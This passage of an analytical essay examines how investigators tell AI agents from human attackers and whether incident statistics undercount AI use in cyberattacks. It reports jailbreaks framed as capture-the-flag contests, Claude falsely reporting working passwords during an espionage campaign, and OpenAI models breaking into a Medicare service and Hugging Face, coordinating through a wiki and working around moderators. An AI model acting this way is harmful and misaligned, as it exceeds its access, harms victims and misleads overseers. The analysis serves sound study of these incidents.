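Speed alone would have been weak evidence. Elastic reports about 17,600 reconstructed actions from roughly 9 to 13 July, an average of two or three a minute, which is far slower than an ordinary vulnerability scanner.

It is easier to tell an agent from a script by how it reacts to what it finds. The intruder used one weakness to read files on a Hugging Face machine, including secrets and the source code of the program running there. It then used another weakness in the same program to run commands, collected passwords and keys, and moved into other parts of the network. A script can do this only if its author anticipated each step. A skilled person could do it by hand, but would struggle to keep up thousands of actions across so many environments. Volume and adaptation together are therefore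 much better evidence of an agent than either alone, although a person using good automation could also explain them.

Wording from a prompt sometimes seems to end up in the attack. *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (Clark, 2026) describes attacks that researchers at Sysdig observed, mostly on software for running AI models. Web requests normally include a label for the program that sent them. In these attacks, the labels combined "ctf" (capture the flag, a type of hacking contest) with the name of the target software and the catalogue number of a known flaw. Clark thinks the attackers told their models that the work was for such a contest, to get them to write attack code, and that the models then included references to the contest in everything they named.

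The most telling detail is that one attacker opened accounts with passwords that began "MioCtf!". Other attackers named an access key "test-ctf-key" and a cloud session "cve-scan". Clark argues that a person would gain nothing by labelling such fields. But someone running many attacks might use labels to keep track of them, and some of the request labels ended in words such as "refresh" and "diag", which would suit that purpose.

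Sysdig did not see any of the prompts. Two sources it tracks as separate attackers used identical request labels against several targets. Clark acknowledges that the two may be working together or sharing a tool, but thinks it more likely that each gave a model a similar prompt. A shared tool seems the better explanation, since two models would probably vary the wording at least slightly. A model may well have written that tool, which would make these AI-assisted intrusions, but the labels do not show that an agent was choosing the steps.

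### Records held by AI companies

An AI company can look up the prompts an attacker sent to its model, while the victim's investigators have to guess at them. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run through Claude Code, in this way. According to its November 2025 account, the company investigated for ten days, during which it banned accounts and notified affected organisations. The attackers had tried to get into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases.

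Anthropic's records also contained false claims by Claude, which sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. A log can prove that a model issued a command or reported a success, but confirming the success requires evidence from the target. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical details, such as server addresses, that other investigators could have looked for in their own logs, so outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's account.

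More documents are available about the breach of an Australian government website in June 2026. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed government sites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, with no criminal directing them. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked one model how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When the model couldn't find the figure, it broke into a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

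Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages released in parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare service |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
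| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email in a routine check of an inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw exists |

OpenAI discovered the breach in its own records 54 days after it happened, and told the agency another month later. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI was reviewing old training runs because of the Hugging Face intrusion. Without that separate incident, the breach might have gone unnoticed for longer.

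OpenAI also said in its first email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By late September, according to Stanciuc, the company was saying that the model had taken login credentials. If so, OpenAI changed its reading of its own records on an important point within three weeks. Services Australia could test for the flaw itself, but it had no records like OpenAI's of what the model had been trying to do.

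The Hugging Face case also shows that having records of an attack does not guarantee recognising it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the evaluation could continue. According to Fortune (2026), the main attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

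Each of CLOSEDQUORUM's four providers could see the request sent to its own model, but not how the other models voted. Attackers who run a model privately leave no provider records, but Check Point found that unreliable results and hardware costs of $5,000 to more than $50,000 put criminals off. Those obstacles matter less to a well-funded state agency, so provider records may not cover some of the most capable attackers.

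Outside checks on these records are rare. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also describes how researchers working from public evidence found that OpenAI agents had been leaving messages for one another on a German wiki, and that one had posted a workaround when moderators began deleting the pages. The activity stopped abruptly after visits that the researchers linked to OpenAI. They inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down, but only OpenAI's records could confirm this.

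## Whether incident records undercount AI use

Few attacks receive as much outside scrutiny as the one on Hugging Face. For most, the only record is what the victim's own investigators wrote, and yearly threat reports combine these records. Their count of AI cases therefore depends on how often investigators recognise AI as well as how often attackers use it. Missed cases make the count too low, and AI labels applied without evidence make it too high.

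### The case for an undercount

Incident records may undercount AI use because an attack can leave no sign of it. Compilation and tidying remove many signs of AI authorship, so analysts will miss some AI-written code even when they have the file, and often there is no malware file. CrowdStrike classed 82% of its detections in 2025 as malware-free, up from 51% in 2020. In such attacks, the intruder typically logs in with a stolen password and uses the administrative tools already on the network. The log entries are the same whether the intruder already knew which commands to type or asked a chatbot.

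The 82% is a share of detections rather than intrusions, and one intrusion can set off several detections. Malware-free intrusions can also involve code. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) lists the use of command lines or scripting tools in 45.9% of cases. CrowdStrike reports that the ransomware group Punk Spider used scripts written by Gemini to extract passwords from backup software. Many malware-free intrusions therefore leave commands or scripts that an analyst can read, if the system logged them.

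Attackers also remove traces of their activity, which Mandiant saw in about a quarter of cases. Espionage groups favour routers and similar devices, which have little storage and cannot run normal security software. Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings, that intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM have stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep logs for only 90. If AI helped such an intruder get in, those organisations would no longer have the logs from that day when they investigated.

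Victims normally can't get the attacker's own files or the AI company's records, which could settle whether the attacker used AI. Investigators must therefore be missing some AI use, and probably a lot of it. But this lack of access isn't enough to estimate how much they miss, because that also depends on how often attackers use AI.

### Assuming AI by default

Check Point Research's analysts took the malware framework VoidLink for a team's work until the developer's files leaked. Based on that case, Check Point advises analysts to treat AI involvement in malware development as "a default working assumption", even without visible signs. Elsewhere in the same digest, it gives the milder advice to consider AI a possibility from the outset.

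One exposed case, VoidLink, supports the milder version. A model wrote advanced malware and the first analysts did not notice, so a lack of obvious signs cannot rule out AI. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. A better reason to expect AI use is that criminals use the same coding assistants as other programmers, so malware written in 2026 probably involved one at some point.

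Check Point Research adds that most observable evidence comes from criminal forums, where relatively unskilled people ask a model for malware as if typing into a search engine. More capable attackers leave far fewer traces there. If so, the known cases make criminal use of AI look clumsier than it is. This is hard to test, because the forums would look the same if capable attackers hardly used AI.

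Assuming by default that attackers use AI is sensible when planning defences, because there is little harm in expecting them to build tools quickly. The assumption doesn't suit an incident database. If analysts labelled every case as involving AI, they would miss no actual AI use, but the label would no longer distinguish one case from another.

### What incident reports record

An investigator who does recognise AI may have no obvious place to record it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 incidents from almost a hundred organisations. Verizon converts them all to a common format called VERIS, which has seven main categories for what the attacker did: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. None is for AI, so a phishing email written by a model belongs under "social" and AI-written ransomware under "malware".

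Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 actions in their study to entries in MITRE's catalogue of techniques, but found no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack or decides where to go next. CrowdStrike describes its category of "interactive intrusions" as human-driven, but the category could include intrusions run by AI, because an agent that logged in with a stolen password and issued commands would look much the same.

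Verizon's findings about AI come from Anthropic's enforcement data on 793 attackers, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a blog post by jcmunera (2026). The median attacker sought AI help with 15 documented techniques, and less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware work involved techniques with at most one known malware example. Everyone in the sample had used AI, since Anthropic would otherwise have had no record of them, so the data can show what attackers use AI for but not what share of breaches involved it.

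Mandiant does not give the share of incidents that involved AI either. Its page on AI consists of examples, such as QUIETVAULT, a password stealer that looks for AI command-line tools on the victim's machine and uses any it finds to search for configuration files. In the introduction, Mandiant judges that 2025 was not the year AI became the direct cause of breaches. It still attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

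Mandiant's statement is a judgement about causes, so it would be compatible with AI use in 5% of its cases or in 80%. If a company leaves a server unpatched, Mandiant can reasonably blame the missing patch whether a person or a model wrote the attack code. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, found it difficult to confirm whether AI had caused an increase in incidents.

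### Counting attackers instead of attacks

The best-known figure for growth in AI use comes from CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, which gives an 89% rise from 2024 to 2025 in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". The chapter on AI does not define that term or give the number of attacks behind the percentage.

One of the chapter's charts shows the rise in incidents for four groups that use AI. One of the rises is 134%, the same increase that CrowdStrike later reports for Punk Spider's intrusions, which reached 198 in 2025 from an implied total of about 85 in 2024. The chart therefore appears to include all of that group's intrusions, whether or not anyone saw AI in them. It also shows a rise for Fancy Bear, CrowdStrike's name for APT28, whose listed use of AI is LAMEHUG. That malware first appeared in mid-2025, so the 2024 incidents in the comparison can't have involved it.

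If CrowdStrike produced the 89% in the same way, the figure measures how active certain groups were. It may also exaggerate the growth in their attacks, because a group that attacks more often gives investigators more chances to catch it using AI. Groups that were unusually active in 2025 would then be more likely to be labelled as AI users, and their attacks would show a rise over 2024 even if AI had made no difference.

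CrowdStrike's (2026) announcement of its report has the subheading "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%". It also mentions malicious prompts at more than 90 organisations. According to the full report, these organisations were customers whose systems ran code from one set of poisoned software packages, so the same event could count as one attack or as more than 90.

By August, eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) was listing an 89% surge in "AI-enabled cyber threats" among the findings of CrowdStrike's next report. That report then got its own entry, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026), in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. A count of the monitor's entries would therefore include one for a company's report about attacks, some of which may already have their own entries.

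*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, used a similar method with more dramatic results. It attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks (80.83%) to groups that use AI. That total equals the number of attacks in 2024 by eight named groups, led by LockBit with 815. For four of the eight, the paper's source is a general overview from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For Akira, the source is a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". Although this is a forecast for 2025, the paper counted Akira's 314 attacks from 2024.

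The total is just as doubtful. Another table in the paper lists ten "AI-associated" groups, the same eight plus Play (340 attacks in 2024) and Medusa (199). The ten groups' attacks that year add up to 2,811, which is also the paper's figure for all recorded ransomware events. The 80.83% therefore seems to be the eight groups' share of attacks by these ten groups, not of all ransomware attacks.

Security researchers criticised the paper on other grounds. Techzine's *Report on AI driven ransomware gave misleading picture* describes complaints that it was unclear how the paper's researchers had established AI use, and that some of the malware had been inactive for years. The paper names the 2017 outbreaks WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense,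 and that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper. A trade press article, Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025), had already described the attacks as "powered by artificial intelligence".

Beaumont was right about the method, but his own conclusion also went too far. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as writing that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". His reason was that incident responders keep finding stolen passwords and unpatched devices, but those findings show how attackers got in, not who or what wrote the ransomware. FunkSec is a probable counterexample to his claim.

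Verizon's figures were also misreported, though no dubious counting was involved. The company found that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, with or without AI. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), added the words "in an AI world". An early version of Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) called the flaws "AI-detected vulnerabilities". Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* reported in its headline that AI helped hackers in 31% of breaches, and Thailand's computer emergency team repeated this in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (ThaiCERT, 2026).

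Many of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike opens its report by arguing that AI-driven attacks require defences that work at machine speed, and presents its own platform as the answer. Two of the MIT paper's four authors worked for the company Safe Security, and the paper recommends AI-powered risk management. A vendor can also gain from playing AI down, if its message is that customers' existing products are enough. These interests don't make a figure wrong, but they are a good reason to distrust one published without a stated rule for what was counted.

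### Twelve samples out of 405

Unit 42 reported much less alarming results in August 2026. It gathered 405 AI-related malware samples from its company's analysis service, VirusTotal and published research, and searched customers' records for them. Only 12, or 3%, had appeared on customers' machines. Most of the others were researchers' demonstrations, samples used to test defences, or ordinary malware with an AI brand name. Some of the demonstration ransomware listed a Bitcoin payment address from which nobody can retrieve money.

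This is good evidence that most AI-labelled samples in public collections were never used in an attack, so counting uploads would give far too high a number. Even the 12 include doubtful cases. One, which Unit 42 classes as a fake AI application, was disguised as a recipe finder and reached more than 50 organisations. Another was included because it arrived alongside AI-branded bait.

The study's data from customers' machines are also older than its publication date suggests, running from December 2024 to June 2025. Any malware that first appeared later, such as VoidLink, would count as never having reached a customer.

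The main problem, which newer data would not solve, is that Unit 42 started with samples that already had some known connection to AI and measured how many of them reached customers. To estimate the undercount, we would need to know how much of the malware that reached customers involved AI. If a model wrote a password stealer and nobody noticed, the program may be on thousands of machines but would not be among the 405 samples. Researchers advertise the AI in their demonstrations, while criminals have little reason to disclose their use of it, so the collection was likely to contain more demonstrations than attacks.

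*AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) treats the 12 samples as evidence about the success of AI malware. Judging success would require a comparison with ordinary malware, but Unit 42 does not say what share of ordinary samples reaches its customers. Unit 42's study also does not show that attackers seldom use AI. Its *Incident Response Report* (2026) says that attackers moved to "routine operational use" of AI in 2025. Both findings can be true because an attacker can use AI every day without producing a file that anyone would label as AI malware.

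Unit 42 makes one inference about AI authorship. It counts seven versions of FunkSec from 1 to 6 January 2025 and considers that pace suggestive of AI-assisted development. Its own table lists eight, which is the number needed to reach the total of 12. Either count is weak evidence, because a programmer can change a project name or a ransom note and compile a new version within minutes. The number of versions is therefore a poor measure of how much code anyone wrote. Unit 42 also gives no comparison with ransomware developers who work without AI. The shared encryption flaws that CrowdStrike traced to WormGPT are a better reason to suspect that a model was used.

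### Correcting a recorded share

An invented example shows how both kinds of error affect the count. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 cases involve AI. Investigators recognise 10% of them (the detection rate) and wrongly apply the label to 2% of the other 500 (the false positive rate). They record 60 AI cases, of which 50 are real and 10 are false, so AI appears to be involved in 6% of cases instead of 50%. Anyone who checked the published cases would find five out of six labels correct, but would not see the 450 AI cases that investigators missed.

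If both rates are known, a simple formula recovers the true share:

true share = (recorded share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the example, that is (6% − 2%) ÷ (10% − 2%), or 50%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The table shows how much the result changes with the two rates when the recorded share stays at 6%.

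| Detection rate | False positive rate | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 4% | 33% |
| 30% | 2% | 14% |
| 60% | 2% | 7% |
| 30% | 6% | 0% |

In the last row, all 60 recorded cases are mistakes, and the true share would still be zero if the detection rate were higher. A recorded share of 6% can therefore be a large undercount or entirely the result of mistakes, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

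The formula is least reliable when the two rates are close together, because a small error in either then changes the result a lot. If the rates are equal, it gives no answer. For example, if analysts labelled every case as AI, both rates and the recorded share would be 100%, however many cases actually involved AI.

Trends are no more reliable than single figures. If half of all cases involve AI in each of two years, but investigators improve their detection rate from 10% to 21%, recorded cases rise from 60 to 115. That is an increase of more than 90% with no change in what attackers do. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts they rated medium-risk or higher grew from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

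CrowdStrike, Mandiant and Unit 42 do not publish either rate alongside their figures, but investigators could estimate both. To estimate the false-positive rate, they could look for their signs of AI use in scripts written before late 2022, when ChatGPT made language models widely available. Nearly every script they labelled as AI-written would be a false positive. The rate may be higher for scripts people write now, because programming habits have changed since then, partly through learning from AI-written examples.

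The detection rate is harder to estimate because it requires attacks known to involve AI, some of which could come from AI companies' records. When a company tells a victim that its model was involved in an attack, someone could check whether the victim's investigators had already recognised the AI. Among the victims of OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face had recognised it, but Services Australia had not noticed the break-in. A few dozen such comparisons would give a rough rate, but only for attacks that involved a commercial model and that its provider noticed.
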